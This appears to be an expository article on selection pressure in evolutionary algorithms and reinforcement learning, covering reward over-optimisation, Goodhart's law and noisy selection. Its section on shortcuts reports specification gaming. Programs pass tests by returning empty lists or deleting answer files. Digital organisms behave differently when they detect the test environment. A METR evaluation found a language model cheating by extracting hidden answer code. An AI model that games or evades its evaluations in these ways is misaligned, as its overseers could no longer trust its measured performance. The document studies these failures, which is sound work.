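# Selection pressure on AI agents and the stability of learned behaviour

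## Selection across generations and episodes, and what counts as stable behaviour

Selection pressure on AI agents is how strongly differences in score affect which agents or actions a training process keeps and copies. Two families of training methods depend on it. Evolutionary algorithms score each agent in a population and build the next population from altered copies of the higher scorers. Reinforcement learning usually trains a single agent and makes the actions that earned reward more likely. Engineers use these methods when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write it down, as with the gait of a walking robot. They supply a score and a training procedure, which together produce the behaviour. Behaviour that scores well may not last when training continues or the surroundings change.

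In *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, Floreano and Keller (2010) trace the idea of evolving intelligent machines to Alan Turing, who suggested in the 1950s that mutation and selective reproduction might produce machines too difficult for a person to design. Experiments on evolving the behaviour of autonomous robots began only in the early 1990s, and one of them is small enough to describe in full.

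### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, evolved a controller for Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot 55 mm across with eight infrared proximity sensors, six on one side and two on the other. The robot drove in a looped corridor 8 to 12 cm wide. Its policy, the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does, was a neural network with one layer of weights from the eight sensors to the two motors, plus feedback connections between the motor outputs. The experimenters wrote each network's weights and thresholds as a string of numbers and began with 80 random strings.

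The scoring came first. The computer loaded one string at a time into the network, so that a single physical robot stood in for all 80, and let it make 80 moves of 300 milliseconds each. The score by which an evolutionary algorithm ranks its agents is their fitness, and here it was

fitness = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

where V is the average speed of the wheels, Δv the difference between the two wheel speeds, and i the reading of the most active proximity sensor, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot that stands still has V = 0 and earns nothing. A robot that spins on the spot at full speed has Δv = 1 and also earns nothing. One that drives at half speed, almost straight (Δv = 0.04) and with its strongest sensor reading at 0.2, earns 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32.

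The algorithm then chose parents by roulette-wheel selection, in which a robot's chance of being picked at each draw is proportional to its rescaled fitness. It copied the chosen strings, sometimes swapping the tails of two of them (crossover, with probability 0.1), and mutated the copies by shifting numbers up or down by as much as 0.5 (with probability 0.2). It then scored the 80 new strings. Each round, called a generation, took about 39 minutes. This included five seconds of random driving between robots, so that no robot gained or lost from where the previous one had stopped. By about the 50th generation, the best robots were driving smooth laps without touching the walls.

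The loop also works at a much larger scale. In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) applied a still simpler version to networks with more than four million parameters that played Atari video games. They scored a population of about a thousand networks and kept a fixed number of the top scorers as parents (truncation selection). They made each new network by copying a randomly chosen parent and adding random noise to every parameter. They also carried over one unaltered copy of the best network, and they did not use crossover. On 13 games, the evolved networks performed about as well as the reinforcement learning methods of the time, though the comparison is imprecise because training budgets and test conditions differed.

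### One update of a policy-gradient learner

A reinforcement learner could learn the same corridor task with much the same network. The formula above, computed after every move, would be the reward, the number the learner receives for its actions and learns to increase. The network would output probabilities for the possible moves, and the robot would choose each move at random according to them. Eighty moves make one episode, a complete attempt at the task.

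*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the update for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. For each move in the episode, the algorithm calculates the return, which is the total reward from that move to the end, and subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the usual return from that situation. It then changes the network's weights in proportion to the difference, making the move more probable if the difference is positive and less probable if it is negative.

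Suppose the robot was equally likely to turn left or right near some wall, turned left, and collected 15 over the rest of the episode, against a baseline of 12. In the simplest policy, with one adjustable number for each action and a step size of 0.02, the probability of turning left there rises from 50% to 51.5%. If the robot had collected only 9, the probability would have fallen to 48.5%. The algorithm makes an adjustment like this for each of the 80 moves, discards the episode, and runs another with the new policy.

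The left turn may have had nothing to do with the extra 3. Working out which actions contributed to a return is known as the credit assignment problem (*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). In the simplest version of REINFORCE, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives, every action in an episode is reinforced in proportion to the episode's total return, so a bad turn in a good lap is reinforced along with the good ones. The difference between good and bad turns shows up only over many episodes. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the method as favouring actions correlated with high return, though such actions do not necessarily cause it.

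The two processes differ more sharply in where random variation enters. Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, compared an evolution strategy, which perturbs a network's parameters and moves them towards the perturbations that scored well, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy. Each network in the evolution strategy acts almost without randomness, whereas PPO varies the individual actions. In the Atari games Centipede and Breakout, the evolved players moved to one exact spot and stayed there. That tactic beat PPO in Centipede but lost to it in Breakout, where staying put is a mediocre solution that prevents the players from reaching better ones. The PPO players could not have held the spot because their random actions kept moving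 them off it, so they had to learn to hit the ball from different positions. Selecting for the same score can therefore produce different behaviour, depending on whether the process varies parameters or actions.

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced population-based training (PBT), which combines selection with gradient-based learning. PBT trains many networks side by side with gradient updates and periodically replaces the weights of poor performers with copies of the weights of better ones. It also slightly alters the copies' hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that gradient updates do not adjust.

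### The arithmetic of selection

Selection taken by itself, without mutation, fits in one line. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, gives it for a population that consists of several types:

new share = old share × (fitness of the type ÷ mean fitness of the population)

Suppose a population has two types, one with fitness 1.1 and a share of 1%, the other with fitness 1.0 and a share of 99%. The mean fitness is 0.01 × 1.1 + 0.99 × 1.0 = 1.001. After one generation the fitter type has a share of 0.01 × 1.1 ÷ 1.001, or about 1.099%, a change too small for an observer to notice. But the ratio of the fitter type to the less fit one compounds, growing by a factor of 1.1 every generation.

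| Generation | Share of the better type |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 25 | 9.9% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 75 | 93% |
| 100 | 99% |

The better type's share passes one half in the 49th generation. Under the same equation, shares stay constant if all types have equal fitness. This qualifies a claim by Milano and Nolfi that evolutionary algorithms do not suffer from sparse reward because they add up reward over whole episodes. If reward is so rare that every member of the population earns the same total, selection cannot favour any of them.

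The equation also omits mutation and assumes an infinite population, as *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) points out, so a type with a share of zero can never appear. In a population of 80, a 1% share is less than one robot. If a single robot with fitness 1.1 competes against 79 with fitness 1.0 under roulette-wheel selection, it has about a one in three chance of leaving no copies in the next generation.

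In reinforcement learning, the share of a type corresponds to the probability of an action, and fitness corresponds to expected reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats the continuous replicator equation as the limit that several standard learning rules approach as their steps become very small. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the corresponding equation for ordinary policy gradient ascent on a softmax policy, the usual way of turning a network's outputs into probabilities. It finds that this equation is similar to the replicator equation but not identical, while a modified update, the natural gradient, does match. The difference matters most for rare actions. If one of two actions has a probability of 1%, its odds grow under the ordinary policy gradient at about a fiftieth of the replicator's rate for the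 same difference in reward, so a policy that rarely takes a good action will be slow to take it more often.

### Four things "unstable" can mean

Evolutionary game theory defines stability exactly. Harper calls a population evolutionarily stable if selection drives out any small group of mutants that differs slightly from it. A population made up entirely of the type with fitness 1.1 is stable in this sense, but only while the fitness values stay the same. People who train agents usually worry about something broader, and they use "unstable" for at least four different failures.

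Behaviour is brittle when it scores well under the conditions of selection and fails under small changes to them. The best Khepera robots settled at a top speed of 48 mm per second, although their motors allowed 80, and they did not go faster even when evolution ran on to the 200th generation. When experimenters raised the speed artificially, Floreano and Keller report, the robots collided often, because their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds. At 48 mm per second a robot travels 14 mm between readings; at 80 it would travel 24 mm, in a corridor that leaves it between 25 and 65 mm to spare. Yet Floreano and Mondada had tried some of the same evolved controllers in other rooms, in full sunlight, among unfamiliar objects and on other robots of the same model, and saw no collisions, though they give no count of trials. So a controller can be brittle towards one change and robust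 towards several others. (A change of particular importance, from simulation to a physical robot, has its own name, the reality gap.)

An agent collapses when it loses performance, variety or the ability to learn while training on an unchanged task, and further training does not restore what it lost. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reproduced an earlier finding that PPO with default settings gets gradually worse on several simulated robot tasks if training goes on for longer, though it did not get worse on other tasks of the same kind. The decline can also be much more abrupt. In the language-model experiments of *CPGD* (2025), almost all of the existing methods tested collapsed, several of them midway through the run.

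Cycling occurs when competing agents lose and rediscover the same strategies without making general progress. Floreano and Keller describe populations of predator and prey robots that evolved against each other, where the prey could move twice as fast. The prey first fled at speed, then switched to waiting and backing away from an approaching predator, then returned to fleeing, this time along the walls, and later to a version of waiting. Scores against current opponents can look good even though no strategy lasts, because each side keeps finding an answer to the other.

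The remaining failure, loss of earlier skills, may not show in the training score. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used evolution strategies to train language models on mathematics and reasoning. The models scored nearly as well as models trained with a similar amount of computation using GRPO, a common policy-gradient method for language models, but they lost much of their earlier ability. Abdi and colleagues attribute this loss to the updates, which were far larger than GRPO's and changed many more parameters.

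### Selection is not the same as hardship

A harsher environment does not necessarily select more strongly. Hardship is anything that makes an episode difficult for the agent, such as a narrow corridor, a noisy sensor or a penalty. Selection acts only on differences between agents, and a hardship that affects every agent equally may leave those differences unchanged.

How far it does so depends on the selection rule. Suppose a worse floor halves the scores of the two types with fitness 1.1 and 1.0, to 0.55 and 0.50. The mean halves too, and every figure in the table above stays the same. If a penalty instead subtracts 0.5 from each score, leaving 0.6 and 0.5, the better type grows relative to the other by a factor of 1.2 per generation and passes one half in the 26th generation instead of the 49th. This speed-up happens only where chances of reproduction are proportional to raw fitness. *Combining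 Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* describes selection rules that need only a ranking, or a comparison between two candidates at a time. Under those rules, an equal penalty doesn't change which agents get copied.

For a policy-gradient learner, a fixed deduction from every return also cancels out on average. The probabilities of the available actions must sum to one, so a constant that pushes all of them down has no net effect. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that subtracting a baseline does not bias the update, for the same reason. But if the agent can influence the length of the episode, a small penalty on every step takes more from longer episodes, so it favours behaviour that ends the episode early.

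A hazard that every agent faces creates selection pressure when it harms some agents more than others. The Khepera robot has a round body with six sensors on one side and two on the other. Its wheels turn equally well in both directions, and the fitness formula has no term for direction. But robots that drove with the two-sensor side in front tended to get stuck in sharp corners, and they soon disappeared from the population. In all the experiments, the robots came to drive with the six-sensor side in front.

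The predators in the coevolution experiment show the reverse. At one stage they became so good at catching prey that they lost the ability to detect and avoid walls. The walls were still there, but a predator almost always caught its prey before it would have hit one, so the ability to avoid walls gave almost no advantage. Adding more walls would probably not have preserved the skill unless they stood where a predator was likely to hit one before reaching its prey.

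## Choosing the score that agents are selected on

The predators' score hardly reflected their ability to avoid walls, and every score leaves out something its designer cares about, often because it is hard to measure. The score is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality the designer wants. Among poor agents, the two usually rise together, since a simulated creature that moves at all is closer to walking than one that lies still. But selection favours anything that raises the score. Once agents score well and real improvements become hard to find, the remaining ways to raise the score may do nothing for the quality, or may damage it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

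### Shortcuts that satisfy the score

Karl Sims met the problem in 1994, when he evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and the small neural networks that moved their joints. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes his first attempts to evolve movement on land. Sims scored each creature by its average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or a snake-like motion. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over. Some added a somersault, which kept them moving for longer. Falling converts a tall body's potential energy into speed without any coordination of the joints. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before the measurement began.

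Fixing one flaw in a score can create another. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and first scored the greatest height of the centre of gravity, which sometimes produced a tall tower that never moved. He then scored how high the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some scores increased almost tenfold. When he watched the creatures, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The scores alone could not distinguish this from a very good jump, except perhaps by the suspiciously large improvement.

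Software offers even easier shortcuts. GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs faulty code, scores each candidate repair by the tests it passes. When researchers tried it on a sorting program, their tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a repair that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, researchers scored each program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, which gave it and all its competitors perfect scores, so selection could no longer favour good programs over bad ones.

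Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. His system paused at each mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that outpaced its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. After Ofria randomised the inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying, so a fraction of them passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

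Lehman and colleagues picked 32 such stories from 90 submissions because they were good stories, so the collection cannot tell a designer how often to expect this. (Several of the others involve errors in a physics simulator, which selection exploits in much the same way, and an agent that can modify its own code may also be able to reach the code that scores it.)

Language models now cause the same difficulty for the people who test them. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected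 answer. The estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if cheating counts as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400). That interval is so wide because discarding them removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

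A developer who selected models on this score would get very different results depending on how the scorer treated cheating. But the evaluation does not show which training pressure, if any, caused the cheating. METR did not vary the training or attribute the cheating to any part of it, and it notes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

### Over-optimisation curves

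None of these cases shows how strongly agents can be selected on a score before quality falls. Finding this out requires measuring the proxy and the true quality on the same agents while increasing the optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this with language models of the GPT-3 generation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers commonly train such models against a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Because people's comparisons are expensive, the experimenters used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised against the proxies and recorded how the large model's score, which they treated as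 the true score, changed.

They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, which amounts to truncation selection with a single survivor. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. To measure how far either method had moved the policy, they used the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same answers and is zero when they agree. For best-of-n it follows directly from n:

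KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true score over the starting policy fitted these formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α and β are positive constants for a given proxy. In the best-of-n formula, α is the rate at which the true score rises at first, and β governs how soon the curve bends down. The slope of that curve is α − 2βd, so the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). This is exactly half the distance at which the whole gain has gone. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1, at about 37% of the distance at which its gain disappears. (It cannot be right very near the start, since it implies an infinite slope there.)

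With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve looks like this:

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain from best-of-n changes fairly slowly with the number of answers, at least with these constants, because each further step in d requires many times more answers. Ten answers give 83% of the best possible gain, and generating 1,000 instead of the optimal 147 loses only 5% of it. The gain disappears at about 24 million answers.

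Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method cannot be assumed safe for the other.

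For the true score to fall rather than just stop rising, the proxy's errors must grow as the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers might always have been better in the training data, so the proxy would keep favouring length past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think errors of this type account for most of the decline, though they did not isolate them experimentally. Random error alone would not cause a decline. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selection partly picks out lucky scores, but the expected true score still rises with the proxy. When quality and noise have equal variances, half of any apparent gain is real on average, however far selection goes.

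Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. With win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true score, the reinforcement learning formula fitted these algorithms too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

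The 2022 experiments left the role of data unclear. More comparisons helped, but α and β did not follow a clean pattern as their number grew. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a ceiling on the true gain from M comparisons when the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most K:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across possible answers and p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Their proof treats the rewards as independent and normally distributed. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data set the ceiling, and moving the policy further cannot raise it. The budget for K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

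Aouad and colleagues took the true scores from a reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. The highest true score rose in line with √(ln M), which increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this fit had an R² of 0.992, although ln M did almost as well (0.990). With noisy labels, R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963. The experiments used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted sampled answers without training a policy, so the law still needs testing under ordinary reinforcement learning.

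### Why the true score turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of how optimising a proxy can end up lowering the true reward. The explanation doesn't depend on language models or learned proxies. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, weighted by the rewards. The possible sets of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in it. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, a policy that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction gains true reward too at first. Eventually it reaches a face and can only move along it. Moving along the face to increase the proxy further may reduce the true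 reward.

A single choice among three actions can produce the effect. Suppose the true rewards of actions A, B and C are 1, 2 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The angle between the two reward functions is then 60°. From a random policy, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to shift probability from C to A and leave B unchanged. Once C's probability reaches zero, the proxy can rise only by shifting probability from B to A.

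| Stage of optimisation | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C has run out | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The proxy correctly ranks C as the worst action. Its only mistake is the order of A and B, which does no harm until C is gone.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for such declines in small artificial environments: grids, trees and randomly generated decision problems. They drew true rewards at random and mixed them with other random rewards to make proxies. The true reward ended below its earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. That is often enough to worry about, but the figure depends on how the rewards were generated, so it is not an estimate of the chance that a designer's own score will fail.

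### Which average to select on

An agent earns different scores under different conditions, so even when a score has no loopholes, someone has to choose how to combine the results. Suppose behaviour A multiplies its number of copies by 1.5 in good generations and by 0.6 in bad ones, while behaviour B always multiplies its number by 1.0. Good and bad generations are equally likely, and each affects all copies in the same way. A has the higher mean growth factor, 1.05, but one good and one bad generation together leave it with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times its original number, a loss of about 5% per generation. After 100 generations, half of them good, a population of A has shrunk to about 0.5% of its initial size. The mean population size over all possible histories has grown 131-fold, because A becomes extremely numerous in the few histories with many more good generations than bad.

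Long-run growth depends on the average of the logarithms, which is negative for A and zero for B. If each copy's luck were independent, good and bad outcomes would average out within each generation, and a large population of A would grow by 5% each time. So the way an engineer arranges the tests determines which average matters. Under roulette-wheel selection on raw fitness, testing the whole population under one randomly drawn condition per generation will favour B over time, while testing every agent under many conditions and adding up the scores will favour A.

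A lineage can also do better than both. If a quarter of its copies follow A in each generation and the rest follow B, it multiplies by 1.125 or 0.9 and grows by about 0.6% per generation. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, apply this kind of hedging to agents that must sometimes choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. In their model, all copies of an agent face the same situation in a given generation. A share f of them takes the task action, and the others take the conduct action. Then a state common to all of them determines which action earns reward. Each copy that took that action leaves m copies, and the others leave none. The model also assumes that the probabilities stay fixed, that generations are independent, and that the population is so large that f is exact. If the task action earns reward with probability p, the long-run growth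 rate is

growth rate = ln m + p × ln f + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

which is highest when f = p. The growth-optimal lineage takes each action exactly as often as it earns reward. With p = 0.8 and m = 2, the formula gives:

| Share taking the task action (f) | Copies that earn reward, on average | Long-run growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 74% | 1.16 |
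| 1.0 | 80% | dies out, on average in the fifth generation |

A single copy does best by always taking the task action, but a lineage of such copies disappears the first time conduct earns the reward instead.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. If every copy faced its own independent state, always taking the task action would be best for the lineage too. If the state is common only half the time, the best share is 0.88. The result also depends on reproduction being all-or-nothing. In the example of A and B, each outcome has a probability of one half, but the best share of A is a quarter because a bad generation does not wipe out the copies that chose wrongly. Fast growth also does not make a behaviour desirable. Brennan and colleagues accept that selection moves a lineage towards what its environment rewards, which may differ from what people ought to value.

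### What each remedy costs

A designer who knows that a score omits something can add a second score for it and combine the two with fixed weights. Brennan and colleagues study a policy that chooses between the task and conduct actions with probabilities that depend on the weighted scores. They show that if the task has any positive weight, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even in situations where people never reward breaking it. In their simulated environment, even with the weights that lost the least growth, the policy broke a rule with stakes of 2.5 more than half the time when the task's value exceeded 3.4. Giving the task no weight removes the problem, but then the policy never takes the task action more than half the time, even where people almost always want it.

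An alternative to fixed weights is a policy that counts how often each action has earned reward in each situation, and acts in those proportions. After 20,000 simulated generations, it fell behind the best possible growth by 0.5% per generation, compared with about 7% for the best fixed weights. However, later training can undo what it has learned. If only observing the rule earned reward in the policy's first 100 encounters with a situation, and only the task earns reward in the next 100, it will end up breaking the rule half the time. If an evaluator checks one decision per encounter during that second period, the first violation is more likely than not within 12 encounters. A learner that gives older experience less weight can reverse much sooner. With a discount of 10% per encounter, it breaks the rule at least half the time within seven encounters, however long its earlier training lasted.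 These results are about an idealised learner, and the experiments with small neural networks in *Alignment by Socialization* do not establish that deployed language models behave the same way. A hard prohibition prevents the reversal, but experience cannot correct the prohibition if it is wrong.

Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point is a more general remedy, since the designer doesn't need to know what the score leaves out. Gao and colleagues did this by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. The penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but the true score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty affected it in the same way as stopping training sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. KL divergence is also a crude measure of risk, because a policy can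 move a long way in directions that don't matter, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a narrower correction, for the length of answers, over-optimisation remained and may have got worse.

If a penalty works mainly by halting the policy early, the designer might as well choose the stopping point directly. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The designer tracks how much proxy reward each step gains for the distance it moves the policy, and stops before the first step where this rate falls below sin θ times the proxy's maximum rate. In the three-action example, the rate is 1.41 until C runs out and 0.71 afterwards. With θ at its correct value of 60°, the threshold is 1.22, so optimisation stops at the peak of the true reward. If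 the designer wrongly set θ to 20°, the threshold would be 0.48 and optimisation would continue through the whole decline that follows the peak.

When the limit θ was set correctly, the rule prevented every decline in the experiments. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the permitted angle could fall, even though the actual one would often have kept rising. That loss is reasonable where a decline would be dangerous, but too large where it would only be a nuisance. Finding θ also requires expert judgement or some other expensive measure of the true reward.

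The same money may be better spent on fresh comparisons. If people label the current policy's answers at intervals and the designer retrains the reward model each time, the reward model learns from the kind of answers it now has to score. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run of distance d into k equal rounds would raise the final true score by β × d × ln k. Each doubling of the number of rounds would then add the same gain, but every round needs new labels. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

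## How hard to select, and how to keep luck from being selected

After choosing a score, a designer must decide how strongly to favour high scorers. Strong selection improves a population quickly but leaves few parents. Scores also depend partly on chance, such as where an episode started or which opponents an agent faced, so some parents will have been lucky rather than good.

### Three ways to choose parents

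The Khepera experiment used roulette-wheel selection (also called fitness-proportional selection), and *Deep Neuroevolution* used truncation selection, which keeps only the top scorers. A third common method is tournament selection, in which the algorithm draws a few agents at random, copies the one with the highest score, and repeats this until the new population is full.

Roulette-wheel selection depends on the size of the scores, while the other two depend only on their order. If two agents score 100 and 99, the roulette wheel gives the better one about 1% more copies, while a tournament between them always picks it. Pressure under the roulette wheel therefore tends to fade as a population improves and its members become more alike, unless the designer rescales the scores.

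Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, measured the difference by takeover time, the number of generations in which copies of the best agent fill the population when nothing new arises. For n agents and tournaments of size s, their approximation is

takeover time = (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

For 100 agents the numerator is 4.61 + 1.53 = 6.13. Dividing by ln 2 gives about 9 generations for tournaments of two, and dividing by ln 7 gives about 3 for tournaments of seven. This is because an inferior agent can win a tournament only if every agent in it is inferior, so each generation raises the inferior agents' share of the population to the power s. With tournaments of two, their share starts at 99%, is still 73% after five generations, and falls to 8% after eight and 0.6% after nine.

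If the scores of n agents are spread evenly between zero and the maximum, the takeover time under roulette-wheel selection is about n ln n generations, or 460 for 100 agents. The best agent displaces its nearest rivals slowly because it scores only slightly more than they do. For truncation selection, the lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing* give a takeover time of ln n divided by the logarithm of the number of copies each survivor leaves. Keeping the top 20 of 100 agents means each leaves five copies, so takeover takes about 3 generations.

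These formulas describe average behaviour, but in a single run the best agent can be lost early by chance. If the best of 100 agents exists in a single copy, there is a 13% chance that it enters none of the next 100 two-agent tournaments. With seven agents per tournament, the chance is below 0.1%. Carrying one unaltered copy of the best agent into the next generation, as *Deep Neuroevolution* did, removes this risk.

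### Selection intensity

Selection intensity is how far the selected agents' average score lies above the population's, in standard deviations. When scores are normally distributed and the top fraction p survives,

selection intensity = (height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off) / p

The cut-off for the top 20% lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, where the curve has a height of 0.280, so the intensity is 0.280 / 0.20 = 1.40. For the top 1%, the intensity is 0.0267 / 0.01 = 2.67.

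The intensity of a tournament is the expected score of the best of s random agents. Miller and Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* bases its model of tournament selection on such order statistics and extends it to noisy scores. The model accurately predicted how fast a population converged on a simple test problem, counting the ones in a string of bits.

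| Method | Selection intensity | Takeover time, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tournaments of 2 | 0.56 | 9 generations |
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 7 |
| Tournaments of 7 | 1.35 | 3 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 3 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1 |

Tournaments of two and truncation at 50% both give the best agent about two copies at first. Truncation has the higher intensity because it removes the whole bottom half, while a quarter of the winners in tournaments of two come from that half. The intensity of roulette-wheel selection isn't fixed. It equals the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, so if the standard deviation is 10, the intensity is 1 when the mean is 10 and 0.1 when the mean is 100.

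Selection intensity rises slowly as selection gets stricter. Keeping the top 1% instead of the top 20% leaves one-twentieth as many parents but does not quite double the intensity.

### What selection on noisy scores yields

Selection intensity describes the measured scores, and the true gain is smaller. Call an agent's average over endlessly many episodes its true quality, and suppose that its measured score equals this plus an independent, normally distributed error. The variance of the measured scores is then the sum of the true variance and the error variance. Among agents with the same measured lead over the population mean, the average true lead is smaller by the factor

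true variance / measured variance

The selected agents have a measured lead of selection intensity × measured standard deviation. Multiplying this by the factor gives

true gain = selection intensity × true variance / measured standard deviation

Biologists know this as a form of the breeder's equation. Suppose agents' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, a single episode adds noise with a standard deviation of 3, and the top 20% survive. Averaging over m episodes divides the noise variance by m, so with 10 episodes the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 9/10) = 1.38. If scores are normally distributed, the top 20% average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. The selected agents therefore score 1.40 × 1.38 = 1.93 above the population average, while their true quality is 1.40 / 1.38 = 1.02 above it.

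| Episodes per agent | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.43 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.93 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 1.46 | 1.34 |
| 512 | 1.41 | 1.39 |

The winners' apparent lead is largest after a single episode, when nine tenths of it is luck. Stricter selection does not change that proportion, as with a proxy whose errors are purely random. With 10 episodes, the top 1% appear to be 3.67 better, but their true gain is 1.93. This is still 53% of the apparent gain, though the absolute gap between the two is larger than under looser selection.

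If 32 agents are identical, their scores differ only by luck. The best score will still be about two standard errors too high on average, because the highest of 32 random errors is expected to be that far above zero. With 10 episodes per agent, the standard error is 0.95, so the best score is too high by an average of nearly 2 points. With 512 episodes, the average excess is about 0.27 points.

### When some agents take more risk than others

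The formula for the true gain assumes that luck affects every agent's score to the same degree. When agents differ in how much risk they take, the selection method influences which of them wins. *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* (Goschin, Littman and Ackley, 2011) demonstrated this with a dice game called Die4. A player rolls a die repeatedly and adds up the numbers, but a 4 ends the game with a score of zero. Each agent consists of one number, the total at which it stops.

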